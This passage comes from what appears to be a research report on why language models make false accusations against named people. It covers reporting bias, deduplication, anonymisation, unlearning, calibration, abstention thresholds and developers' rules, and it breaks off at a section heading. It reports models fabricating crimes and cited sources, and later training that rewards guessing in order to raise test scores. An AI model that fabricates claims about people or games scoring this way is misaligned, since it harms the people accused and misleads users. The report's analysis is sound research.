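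The models predicted individual answers almost as well as simple regressions fitted to human data. Their predictions were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, compared with about 23 to 24 for the regressions. But their estimates of an intervention's average effect were off by about 9 points, compared with a little over 4 for the regressions. Since these errors are in points on the scale, low variation can't account for them by arithmetic alone.

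The errors were largest for actions, apparently because the models predicted people's actions from their beliefs. Among the real participants, belief in climate change correlated only weakly with action (0.11). In one model's simulations, the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 with a prompt to reason from a theory linking values to behaviour. When Li and Ji rewrote some of the interventions to argue against climate concern, the predicted effects on belief and policy support fell, but the predictions for action didn't change in any consistent direction.

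Reporting bias outside science might explain part of this error. People who act on a belief often write about both the belief and the action, but people seldom write that they worry about the climate and do nothing about it. A model trained on their writing could easily overestimate how often beliefs lead to action. This is only a guess, because Li and Ji had no counts of how often people write about each case.

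The models' estimates of effects also changed so much with the prompt that they hardly count as beliefs. When the researchers gave the models examples of answers from similar people, the individual predictions improved, but the predicted effects became less accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For actions, the error of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku rose from 8 to 44 points.

Models also make mistakes where the published research is sound. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 45 hypotheses from 12 well-known studies, such as the finding that people avoid risk when a choice mentions gains but accept it when the same choice mentions losses. Later research on humans supported all 45, so a model that took the literature at face value should have done well. Instead, the models scored between 0.36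 and 0.59, depending on the model and the prompt, on a measure that estimates how often their simulations lead to the same conclusions as the human studies. Their scores for the size of the effects were even lower, from about 0 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement.

Publication bias can't easily explain why simulated people fail to show an effect that the literature reports and later research supports. But it could affect the score for effect sizes, because Liu and colleagues compared the simulations with the published studies they had reconstructed. They give details of follow-up research for three of the hypotheses, and all nine follow-up estimates are smaller than the original, although the studies don't all use the same measure. A model that accurately predicted the smaller effects would get a lower score.

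### How to isolate publication bias

The evidence that models exaggerate effects is stronger than the evidence that publication bias is the reason. GPT-4 doubled effects, as one would expect of a model that had learned from published papers, but this could also be because simulated people vary too little or because models draw unjustified conclusions about behaviour. The main cause may differ between tests, and some of the exaggeration may appear only when a model plays a participant.

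Lee suggests a more specific test. Researchers could measure how often published papers report success in several medical fields, and use trial registries to find out how often trials in those fields succeed. If publication bias misleads models, they should overestimate success most in the fields where the published record is most skewed. Low variation between simulated people wouldn't produce that pattern, especially if researchers asked the models for a probability instead of having them simulate people.

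Researchers could run a similar test in psychology by asking models to predict the results of registered reports published after the models' training data ended, as differences between averages in the original units. Many of these results should be null, since more than half of the registered reports that Scheel and colleagues examined had no positive finding. If a model predicted clear effects in nearly all of them, low variation couldn't be the cause. The researchers could then compare topics for which the model's corpus contained failed replications with topics for which it contained only successes. If the model exaggerated effects much more where the failures were missing, that would be good evidence that publication bias was the cause.

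## Can the training data be curated to remove the skew?

Paik and colleagues consider it infeasible to remove reporting bias from all of a model's training data, because the bias is part of how people communicate and modern models need enormous amounts of text. Gordon and Van Durme also saw "no silver bullet". Developers can still try to fix parts of the problem by changing how much each document counts, adding facts that writers left out, labeling documents, removing names, or making a trained model forget a person. They already use several of these methods, but usually to save computing power or protect privacy, and they rarely check how the methods affect a model's beliefs about people.

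### Counting each event once

The formula for reporting bias suggests a direct way to correct it. If writers mention one kind of event 200 times as often as another, a developer could give each mention of the first kind 1/200 of the weight, either by including fewer documents that mention it or by reducing how much each one changes the network. Removing duplicates is the simplest version of this, since it makes fifty copies of an arrest story count as one.

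In the invented case from earlier, a newspaper reports the arrests of 1,000 people. Courts convict half of them, but the newspaper reports only 50 of the convictions and 10 of the dismissals and acquittals. Suppose other outlets copy these stories, so that each arrest appears in five articles, each reported conviction in four, and each reported dismissal or acquittal in one.

| | Arrests | Convictions | Dismissals and acquittals | Convictions as a share of outcomes |
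| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Articles as published | 5,000 | 200 | 10 | 95% |
| One article per event | 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| Weighted by reporting rate | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| What happened | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 50% |

Removing the copies lowers the share of convictions from 95% to 83%. To lower it to the true 50%, a developer would have to know that the newspaper reported 10% of the convictions and 2% of the other outcomes, and count each conviction 10 times and each dismissal or acquittal 50 times. Nobody has good figures like these for real newspapers. The model would also train on the same ten stories about dismissals and acquittals 50 times each, making it more likely to memorise them.

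The corpus contains outcomes for only 60 of the 1,000 people. For the other 940 it has only an arrest story, and reweighting can't add the missing reports. With perfect weights, a model that had to guess a verdict would no longer lean towards conviction, but it still wouldn't know that a court had acquitted a particular woman among the 940.

A model trained on balanced data can still be skewed. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (2023) reweighted a set of sentence pairs so that single words revealed less about the right label. This improved or roughly preserved the balance for all but two of the 137 words examined. However, a model could still learn the same associations from combinations of words.

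### Finding the copies

News contains a lot of copying. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared 200,000 English news articles by their overlapping five-word sequences and found that 18.9% were near-copies of an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because many articles' matches weren't in the sample. Of 150 matched pairs classified with an AI assistant's help, 52 were news agency stories and 40 were articles shared within one media group. Another 27 only shared standard text, such as a login page, and weren't copies.

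This kind of matching misses rewritten stories. The program recognised 92% of reprints with light edits, such as a missing agency credit, but none of the 600 versions reworded by three language models. A different test, which checked whether the later article introduced new names and figures, caught 81 to 91% of the machine rewrites. It caught only 17% of the articles in which journalists had reworked an agency story or press release, because journalists usually add details of their own.

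Rewritten copies probably matter more as models improve. In *Scale Dependent Data Duplication*, Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) measured how individual documents would adjust a network. In weaker models, the adjustment depended largely on surface features such as the language. As models became more capable, a document and its translation produced increasingly similar adjustments. Fifty separately written stories about one arrest may therefore affect a capable model much as fifty exact copies would. To count them only once, a developer would have to group articles by event, and would lose the details and independent confirmation that some of them contain.

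Developers also have reasons to keep copies. The developers of the web corpus FineWeb removed duplicates only within each crawl of the web, because removing them across all crawls made models perform worse. This method can leave many copies. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) describes a collection of state media articles deduplicated in the same way. Keeping one version of each page reduced its English part from 79 million articles to 21 million. An old crime story that stays online for years could likewise enter a corpus many times.

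Removing duplicates can even remove a correction. If a newspaper adds a line about an acquittal to an old arrest story, the two versions are nearly identical. Metales and colleagues' rule keeps the earliest report in each group, so it would discard the added line. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* instead keeps the latest version of each page, which would preserve it.

It isn't clear how much removing copies changes what a model learns. Metales and colleagues trained a small model on a simulated news stream in which each false claim came with ten copies. The model learned 86% of the false claims about invented people when it trained on every report and 83% when it trained only on the first, a difference that chance could explain. Removing copies did help when another model selected which claims to learn. For example, phi4 accepted 57% of the copied false claims when it saw every report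 and 33% when it saw one per group of copies, while its acceptance of true claims hardly changed.

But the small model rehearsed the claims it had accepted, whereas a model in pretraining may read an article once and not retain it, so copies should matter more in pretraining. *Merlin* (2026) reports that an earlier team reduced word-for-word memorisation about tenfold by removing repeated passages. Removing duplicates is therefore more promising than the experiment suggests for a private person with one widely copied arrest story.

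### Adding what writers leave out

A developer could match verdicts and dismissals in court records to the arrest stories and add the missing outcomes to them. No published attempt is known. Doing this would add more personal data to the corpus, and a wrong match between two people with the same name would create a new false accusation. Swiss case law makes up 2.7% of the text in one late stage of pretraining for Apertus 1.5, the version that Xu and colleagues tested. But Swiss courts generally publish decisions without the parties' names, so a model could learn from them how cases end but not who was acquitted.

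Developers could also add generated documents to the training data. Slocum and colleagues needed thousands of them to give a model one false belief, and the same method should work for a true belief, such as that someone was acquitted. However, doing this for every acquitted person would be expensive, and the documents might strengthen the link between each person's name and the charge.

General facts are easier to add than facts about individuals. People readily write down what they normally omit when asked, as the volunteers in Kamath and colleagues' caption experiment did. *Event knowledge in large language models* suggests adding facts collected this way, and Gordon and Van Durme suggest also collecting the facts that existing sentences presuppose.

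They also describe a method from Oregon State University that learns from omissions. Someone who mentions that a woman is a Canadian citizen usually leaves out that she was born in Canada, but would probably mention it if she was born in Egypt. A program that accounts for this habit can treat an omission as evidence for the usual case. By the same reasoning, a text that doesn't mention convictions would be slight evidence that a person has none. But such methods don't remove the skew entirely, since writers refer to a "plane that crashed" much more often than a "plane that landed".

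The most direct evidence that negative data can improve a model comes from chemistry, where most models learn from patents for reactions that worked. Toniato, Vaucher and colleagues (2025), in *Negative chemical data boosts language models in reaction outcome prediction*, tried to improve a model that predicts the product of a reaction, using 22 successful and 748 failed reactions from a narrow field. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 22 successes left its accuracy at 54.9%, no better than before. They then trained a second program to distinguish successes from failures, and rewarded the model for predictions that the program classed as successes. Accuracy rose to 58.6%, about six more correct answers on a test of 164 reactions.

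Extra successes helped much more than the failures did. With 220 successful reactions, ordinary fine-tuning reached 68.5%, compared with 63.2% for the method that used failures. On a second dataset, from laboratory screening, the method with failures did slightly better whether successes were scarce or plentiful. Negative data therefore seem most useful where positive examples are rare, but crime reporting and psychology have plenty of positive examples.

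Chemistry also differs from criminal justice because a failed reaction provides information about similar molecules, while one woman's acquittal reveals almost nothing about whether a court convicted someone else. Failed psychology experiments are closer to the chemistry case, since they concern people in general. Lee cites the chemistry result to support publishing more failures, and proposes giving models records of failed clinical trials to see whether their forecasts improve. Lee has not run this test, and warns that publishing many careless reports of failures could be worse than leaving failures unpublished, since some experiments fail only because the method was bad.

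### Labelling sources, dates and corrections

Most pretraining documents aren't labeled with their source. *The SMeL Test* (2025), which tests how well models judge sources, points out that models must therefore distinguish sources mainly by superficial features of style. A developer could add the source and date to every document and note any later correction.

Several teams have tried placing a page's web address in front of its text. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained this way on 60 billion tokens did as well on general tests as one trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Broad topic labels and quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found a similar speed-up from finer quality scores, but no further gain from combining them with addresses.

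These results don't show that the models learned which sources to trust. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), model-generated topics worked about as well as web addresses, and the researchers suggest that both help by grouping related documents. The experiments measured general ability and efficiency, not accuracy about people.

There is better evidence that models can learn to use reliability labels. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, fine-tuned models on text marked with random strings, some of which indicated that the text was useful. In later fine-tuning, the models made more use of new text that carried the mark for useful text. This seems to conflict with Slocum and colleagues' finding that a written warning hardly weakened plausible false beliefs.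 One possible explanation is that Krasheninnikov and colleagues' models had learned in training what the mark meant, whereas Slocum and colleagues' model had not been trained to act on the warning. If so, developers would need to mark outdated claims in the same way throughout a corpus, with enough examples to teach the model the mark's meaning. Nobody seems to have tested such marking on accusations.

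A label can also affect when a model mentions a claim. Slocum and colleagues put a meaningless tag before each generated document and mixed in ordinary web pages, because otherwise the model tended to mention the false claim in answers to unrelated questions. The model still treated the claim as true when asked about it.

Dates raise a different problem, because ordinary pretraining mixes text from all periods. *TiMoE* (2025) trained separate parts of a model on text from different periods, and reports better awareness of time than similar models. This could help a model recognise that an acquittal came after an arrest. If no newspaper reported the acquittal, though, the date shows only that the arrest is old. Models can also use a clear correction label in a prompt, but somebody must first know about the correction and match it to the right story.

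### Personal data, opt-outs and filters

The published data rules for Apertus show how one current open corpus handles personal data. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, describes a program that replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with markers. The program leaves names in, so a report of a plumber's arrest stays in the corpus with the plumber's name but without the email address. Version 1.5 builds on the first version's models, so this filter probably doesn't explain why version 1.5 did well in the developers' defamation test.

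The developers also respect opt-outs by website owners, who can use a file called robots.txt to tell AI crawlers to stay away. They checked these files in January 2025 for up to two million of the largest sites and also removed the excluded pages from earlier crawls, back to 2013. They lost about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of those in other languages as a result.

Site owners, not the people named on their sites, decide whether to opt out. If a newspaper opts out, the corpus loses its reports of acquittals along with its arrest stories, though copies of either from other sites may remain. The developers also kept pages from sites whose robots.txt file they couldn't retrieve, so a closed newspaper's arrest stories could stay in the corpus.

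Filters for toxicity and quality could reduce the skew or make it worse. For the first version of Apertus, the developers removed the 5% of web documents in each of nine languages that a program rated most toxic. The program had learned from examples of several kinds of harmful text, including violence and abuse, so the filter probably removed some crime reports. In version 1.5, nearly half of the text in the early stages of training comes from English web pages that another program rated as educational. That program probably gives low ratings to short items about arrests, but also to short items about dropped charges, and it may rate a long article about a notorious murder highly. Xu and colleagues chose new sources partly by whether they improved scores on general tests, which wouldn't show whether the skew had shrunk or grown.

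### Replacing names or deleting crime reports

*Knowledgeless Language Models* (Cohen, Lechtenbörger et al., 2026) went much further than Apertus and replaced the names of people, places and organisations throughout a corpus before pretraining. Each name became a numbered placeholder that was consistent within a document but not across documents. A court reporter's 500 bylines would then no longer look like one person's, so the model couldn't learn to associate the reporter's name with the crimes in those articles.

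The resulting models scored close to chance on factual questions unless they had documents to consult. With retrieved documents, they did better than models trained on the original text. On one set of questions they answered 44.9% correctly instead of 35.7%, and declined to answer 19% of the time instead of 11%. The models were small, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and Cohen and colleagues fine-tuned them for each task. A general assistant built this way would have to look up almost everything about any public figure.

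The software missed 10 to 13% of the names, and it was more likely to miss rare ones. Cohen and colleagues consider this acceptable because rare names account for little of what a model learns. It is a serious weakness for private individuals, whose names are the most likely to stay in the corpus. Other details can also identify someone, and *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) stresses that replacing names does not make a text anonymous.

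Developers could instead mask names only in the text given to a trained model. *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* (2026) found that this improved scores on a test of factual accuracy, perhaps because the names no longer prompted false associations. But the models did very badly on tasks that required finding facts in documents. Giving each person a consistent false name harmed performance less than deleting names.

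A developer could also delete every crime report that names a person. This would protect people like the plumber, but it would also remove reports of acquittals and true, important reporting on corrupt ministers and fraudulent companies. A model trained on what remained might describe a convicted politician's career without mentioning the conviction. Exempting public figures would require a program to decide who counts as one. Newsrooms make similar decisions when they choose which suspects to name, but they can consider each story separately, whereas a corpus has billions of pages.

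### Making a trained model forget a person

Unlearning methods try to remove chosen knowledge from a model without retraining it from scratch. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) compares several on RWKU, a standard test based on 100 famous people. They include methods that alter a model's internal activity and fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse questions about a chosen person.

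*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) explains that the RWKU benchmark has 13,131 questions about the people a model should forget. More than half are adversarial questions that use methods such as role play or another language to draw out information the model still retains. Another 11,379 questions test whether it has kept related knowledge, and further tests measure its general ability.

Unlearning often leaves some of the targeted knowledge in the model. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measured how much was still detectable in models of up to 7 billion parameters. Attacks recovered the knowledge more often when more of it remained. *RepSelect* (2026) uses a harder test, in which researchers make a model forget ten famous people and then train it on half of the original passages about them to see whether the rest of the knowledge comes back.

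Unlearning also damages other knowledge. In *PreUnlearn*, Su (2026) found that the damage was greatest for closely related material and weaker for more distant subjects, but still extended beyond the field of the forgotten material. If the same holds for people, making a model forget a court reporter could harm what it knows about the trials the reporter covered.

A falsely accused person may want a model to forget only the accusation. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) studies this narrower task for retracted and falsified scientific claims. Developers can also try to overwrite a single fact by editing selected parts of the network. Slocum and colleagues tested such edits and found them shallow, because the model often adopted one consequence of the new fact but not the others.

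RWKU covers people chosen for the popularity of their Wikipedia pages, so its results may not apply to private individuals. If ChatGPT invented the murders it attributed to Arve Hjalmar Holmen, it also had no stored fact about them to forget. Teaching it to refuse questions about Holmen might stop the accusation, but would require training it on his name.

### Has anyone measured the effect on false accusations?

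No published study appears to have counted false accusations against named people before and after a change to the training data. Xu and colleagues tested Apertus 1.5 for defamation, but they did not compare it with a version trained on unfiltered text.

The closest experiment concerns people in general. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) compared models trained on false documents with models trained on matching true ones. One case was a misleading claim from Facebook posts about arson arrests during the 2019–20 Australian bushfires. Models trained on the false posts asserted that police had made arson arrests, even when they had not retained the inflated number. When Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the wording separately, the misleading wording led models to assert the arrests even if the number in the training text stayed at 24. Correcting a figure may therefore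 do little if the misleading sentence around it remains. The experiment tested false text, though, so it doesn't show what would happen if a developer rebalanced true reports.

Tian and Rizoiu also found that a model's direct answers can be poor predictors of its decisions. In another test, models trained on false documents gave the false answer 95.8 to 100% of the time, but chose the matching card in a game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than models trained on true documents. A before-and-after study of accusations should therefore measure decisions as well as answers, such as which job applicant the model chooses.

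Researchers could test whether curation removes the skew by pretraining several small models on versions of the same open corpus, each with one change, such as removing copied crime stories or adding case outcomes. They would need to test the changes separately because developers usually remove duplicates, filter for quality and mask personal data in the same corpus, so comparing finished models wouldn't show which step made the difference.

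## Can calibration stop a model from stating an accusation it cannot support?

A developer who can't remove the skew from the training data can still try to control what the model asserts. If a model could accurately estimate how likely each of its claims was to be true, it could state the likely ones and otherwise answer "I don't know", which researchers call abstention. This depends on calibration, the match between the probability a model gives to its answers and the share of them that are correct. Good calibration should prevent many made-up accusations. It helps less with accusations that come from skewed text, because the skew can distort the probabilities too.

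### How researchers measure calibration

Kalai and colleagues compare a calibrated model to a weather forecaster. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other percentage. To test a language model, researchers ask it many questions with known answers, group its answers by confidence, and compare the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right. They can get the confidence from the probabilities the model gives to words, or ask the model to state a percentage.

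A common summary of calibration is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model is 90% confident in 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and 60% confident in 300 answers, of which 180 are right. The gap is 10 points in the first group and zero in the second, so the average over all 400 answers is 2.5 points. This average is small even though the model's most confident answers are wrong twice as often as they should be. Those answers matter most for accusations, because a cautious model would still state them.

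Calibration also differs from discrimination, the ability to tell true claims from false ones. A model that gave everyone the national conviction rate would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell who had a conviction. In *Truth in Contrast*, Srey, Lucas and colleagues (2026) tested both on factual statements in several languages. Their method uses two estimates from the same model so that errors common to both cancel out, and it greatly improved calibration. But every method they compared was bad at telling true from false in languages with less training text, which makes good calibration much less useful there. Their method also wouldn't necessarily remove reporting bias, because errors that affect the two estimates differently don't cancel out.

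### Calibrated to the text and wrong about the world

In the invented example where 0.1% of people have a conviction, 17% of the mentions in the text were of someone with one. Suppose a model with no other information about a person always estimates a 17% chance that they have a conviction. If researchers test it on people picked from random mentions in web pages, it is perfectly calibrated. If they pick people at random from a population register, its estimate is 170 times too high, even if every sentence in its corpus is true.

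Pretraining leads to the first kind of calibration. Kalai and colleagues explain this by considering a small adjustment that raises or lowers the probability of all the texts a model considers likely. If the adjustment would improve the model's fit to the corpus, training isn't finished. Once no such adjustment helps, the model gives those texts the same total probability as the training distribution does. Like the rest of pretraining, this process compares the model only with the text, not with facts about the world.

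Good calibration on exam questions doesn't show that a model's probabilities about strangers are right, because exam questions are not a random sample of facts about people. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice exam questions after pretraining, and less so after the training that made it an assistant.

### Dividing out the skew

If someone knew the reporting ratio, they could correct the probability. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.60 that a certain man has a conviction, and this figure comes from text frequency alone, because 60% of the mentions of similar people in its corpus are of someone with a conviction. Suppose also that writers mention the convicted people in this group 20 times as often as the others. The odds in the text are the true odds multiplied by this ratio, so dividing by 20 recovers the true odds:

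odds in text = 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.5

corrected odds = 1.5 ÷ 20 = 0.075

corrected probability = 0.075 ÷ 1.075 = about 7%

The main difficulty is that nobody knows the ratio. If it were 2 instead of 20, the corrected probability would be 43%, and if it were 200, it would be 0.7%. The ratio also differs between people. It may be low for senators, because journalists write about them whether or not they have a conviction, and very high for plumbers, most of whom appear in the news only if something unusual happens to them. A single correction for everyone would leave the probability too high for plumbers and too low for senators.

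A model may also have corrected some of the skew already, as large models seem to do with the colours of objects. Dividing by the full ratio would then make the estimate too low.

The correction also shouldn't apply to a specific and reliable source. Suppose a court judgment gives a man's full name, address and date of birth and states that he was convicted. Suppose also, for illustration, that such a document exists for 90% of convicted people and, by mistake, for one in a million others. The document is then 900,000 times as likely to exist if he was convicted as if he wasn't. Starting from the base rate of 1 in 1,000, the odds that he was convicted rise to about 900 to 1, or 99.9%. Dividing these odds by 20 would wrongly lower the probability to 97.8%, because neither the base rate nor the document's reliability came from counting mentions. The correction should apply only to the starting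 estimate, before the model has read anything about the individual.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues put the minimum error rate for birthdays and other arbitrary facts at the share of those facts that appear only once in training. This builds on Alan Turing's finding that the share of a sample seen exactly once estimates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear once, about 20% of similar questions will probably concern birthdays that the corpus doesn't contain. A model that answers those questions has to guess, and 364 of the 365 possible answers are wrong.

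The full formula subtracts several terms from that share, one of which is 2 divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For birthdays this is 2 ÷ 364, which is negligible. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone has a conviction, it is 2 ÷ 1, which makes the minimum error rate negative, so the formula no longer shows that the model must make any errors. Kalai and colleagues use a different result for such questions, based on how well a model of a given kind could separate true statements from false ones. The birthday result is therefore more relevant to the details of an invented crime, such as the date of the trial, than to whether a model will invent a crime.

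A system could avoid such errors entirely by looking up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise replying "I don't know". But Kalai and colleagues also prove that a model that never makes these errors can't be calibrated to its training text. A base model that fits its corpus well will produce some plausible falsehoods, and later training has to teach it to abstain.

Kalai and colleagues argue that later training often teaches models to guess when they are unsure, because developers want high scores on popular tests. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while abstaining never earns one. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

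Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini would rank slightly ahead on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. The newer model declined to answer much more often, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. SimpleQA isn't a test of accusations, and current models probably do better, but a model with that error rate shouldn't make claims about anyone's criminal record from memory.

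Kalai and colleagues propose that the main tests should state a confidence threshold, *t*, in the instructions. A right answer would earn one point, "I don't know" would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. With a threshold of 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, and with 0.9 it is 9. To maximize its expected score, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above *t*. Researchers could test whether it behaves this way by changing the threshold and counting its errors, without asking it to state its confidence as a percentage.

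### How sure should a model be before it accuses someone?

The same reasoning gives a threshold for accusations. Let *b* be the benefit of stating a true accusation and *c* the cost of stating a false one, both compared with saying nothing. If the accusation is true with probability *p*, the expected value of stating it is

*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *c*

This is positive only if

*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

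If a false accusation does 99 times as much harm as a true one does good, the confidence threshold for stating an accusation is 0.99. In the kind of test Kalai and colleagues propose, this threshold would correspond to a 99-point penalty for each wrong answer.

Nobody has measured *b* and *c*, and they vary. A false claim of murder does more harm than a false claim of speeding, and a true claim of fraud helps someone about to invest with the person more than someone who is just curious. The people affected also disagree about the threshold, since the accused person bears most of the harm and the user gets most of the benefit. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to set test penalties by real-world harm for similar reasons. However, any developer whose model answers questions about people is choosing a threshold, explicitly or not.

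A high threshold makes the correction for reporting bias unnecessary in many cases. The man in the earlier example had a probability of 0.60 before the correction and 0.07 after it, so a model with a threshold of 0.99 would withhold the accusation either way. The bias does damage when it makes a model nearly certain. With a reporting ratio of 20, a probability based on text frequency alone would have to exceed 0.9995 before the corrected figure passed 0.99. This could happen to people who share a name with a criminal. If 20 people share a name and writers mention the one with a conviction 2,000 times as often as each of the others, that person gets 99.06% of the mentions. A model that treated all 20 as one person would then pass the threshold and accuse 19 innocent people.

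Hedging an accusation is a poor substitute for abstaining. If a model said there was a 60% chance that a man had killed someone, the statement might be perfectly calibrated and still ruin him. Kreiss and colleagues found that words such as "allegedly" changed what readers thought the reporter believed more than what they themselves believed about the suspect. A vaguer answer can be harmful too. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) explores answers that become less precise as confidence falls, such as giving the country of someone's birth instead of the city. Its dataset covers the births and deaths of 1,640 prominent people. A vaguer birthplace is harmless and more likely to be true. But "he was involved in a child abuse case" sounds like an accusation, even though it is true of a court reporter who covered one.

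### How reliable is models' confidence about people?

A threshold of 0.99 works only if claims with a confidence of 0.99 are right about 99% of the time. There is little evidence on whether this holds for claims about people. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) includes a check of 100 claims from biographies, each with the model's stated confidence. The evidence supported 83 of the claims, contradicted five and was insufficient for 12. Average confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. A supported claim had an 88% chance of getting a higher confidence than a contradicted one, so the model's confidence was informative. But one of the five contradicted claims had a confidence of at least 0.90.

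Five false claims are far too few to measure how often a model is confidently wrong. Finding no errors in *n* answers puts the true error rate below about 3 ÷ *n*, so it would take about 300 highly confident accusations, all correct, to show that fewer than 1% are false. The averages also suggest that a threshold as strict as 0.99 would probably exclude many true claims.

The same paper found that marking mistakes can make a model look overconfident. An automatic check had rejected right answers that didn't match the answer key, for example because one gave a surname and the other a full name. Correcting these mistakes raised the measured accuracy of a DeepSeek model by four points and of Claude Sonnet by three. Accusations would be even harder to mark, since a court may have sealed a record or a conviction may belong to someone else with the same name.

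One solution is to have people check what models say about them. In *MonperrusBench*, Martin Monperrus (2026) tested 29 models on his own biography, where he could recognise any false statement. He also tested whether language models could find the false statements automatically. The best scored 0.93 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of known errors they found with the share of their alarms that were correct. Automatic checking could make a larger study practical. However, one academic's biography doesn't show how models describe people with little public record, and the test counts false statements of every kind, not only accusations.

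### What training to abstain has achieved

Telling a model about the penalty in the prompt may not be enough. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave leading models school mathematics problems and told them the penalty for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, even when they were wrong more than 10% of the time and would have scored better by abstaining. Some tests used a penalty of 100 points, which sets the threshold at about 0.99, as in the example of accusations. The models are about a year old, and a model may find it easier to recognise an unfamiliar name than a mistake in its own arithmetic. Still, an instruction to make accusations only when 99% sure may have little effect on a model whose training didn't include such penalties.

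Training with penalties worked better. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth and others always lie. They subtracted points for wrong answers instead of scoring them as zero. The model learned to answer the puzzles it could usually solve and abstain on many of the others. They also trained versions with different penalties, and each tended to do best when tested with a penalty close to the one used in its training. If this carries over to assistants, a model trained to be moderately cautious about everything would be too willing to make accusations or too reluctant to answer harmless questions.

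Developers can also reward abstention directly. If a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" *r*, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds *r*. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, on several models and datasets, that changing this reward was an effective way to adjust the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. *r* would have to be close to 1 for accusations but could be much lower for birthplaces.

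The training data are a further problem. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) describes the usual approach, in which researchers sort questions by whether the original model answered them correctly, then train it to keep answering those it got right and decline the others. Sorting the questions requires knowing the right answers, which are harder to find for private individuals than for famous people. The approach also treats a wrong birthplace and a wrong conviction as the same kind of failure. Researchers could avoid both problems by inventing people, writing articles in which some of them are reporters or witnesses, and penalising false accusations more heavily than other errors. There is no known published experiment of this kind.

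### Requiring a source that states the person's role

A system that searches the web doesn't have to rely on the model's confidence in what it learned in training. It could be set to state an accusation only if it has found a page that names the person as the accused or convicted party and gives enough detail to rule out someone else with the same name. The system should also check that the page exists, since Robby Starbuck says that Google's AI made up the sources it cited.

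This rule would probably have prevented several of the known false accusations. Martin Bernklau's byline did not contain a claim that he had committed a crime, and according to James Keene, the Wikipedia page cited by Google's summaries did not contain the claim that he was serving life in prison. No true source could have supported the story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classifies companies' responses to AI incidents, lists only one lasting technical change after Holmen's case: ChatGPT began to search current news articles. But a model that can search does not necessarily have to find a source before it makes an accusation. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a search finds nothing useful, a model trained on ordinary tests is still rewarded for guessing.

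Models can also misread the pages they find, so a second model would have to check each accusation against its source. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system drafts 1,000 accusations, of which 700 have a source that supports them and 300 don't. If the checker approves 95% of the supported ones and 2% of the others, the system states 671 accusations, of which 665 (99.1%) have support. If the checker instead approves 5% of the unsupported ones, the supported share falls to 97.8%, below the threshold. The checker therefore has to be very accurate, especially if the first model makes many unsupported accusations. Even then, an accusation that has support could be false, because the source could be wrong.

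### What developers' rules cover

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, notes that a model trying to help might make mistakes, such as giving inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person. It recommends expressing uncertainty and avoiding factual errors, but sets no higher standard of evidence for accusations than for other claims.

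A separate privacy rule is stricter, and neither users nor companies that build on OpenAI's models can override it. The model must not share private or sensitive information about people, even if it is available online, and should cite sources for personal data when possible. For public figures, it may provide generally public information that is unlikely to cause harm. The rule could lead a model to refuse a question about a plumber's criminal record, whether or not the plumber has one. But the rule's examples mostly concern phone numbers and addresses, and a false accusation can also appear in an answer to a question that doesn't ask for anything private, such as one about Keene's net worth.

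The rules are also partly goals. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that the company's released models don't yet fully follow the Spec, which usually describes behaviour up to three months ahead. Training can't cover every situation, and models sometimes learn something other than what their developers intended.

Anthropic's *System Prompts*, a collection of the company's standing instructions for its Claude models, includes a rule against creative writing about real, named public figures. The rule could prevent a fictional story in which a real politician commits a crime, but it wouldn't apply to a factual question about a private person.

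### Blocking whole names

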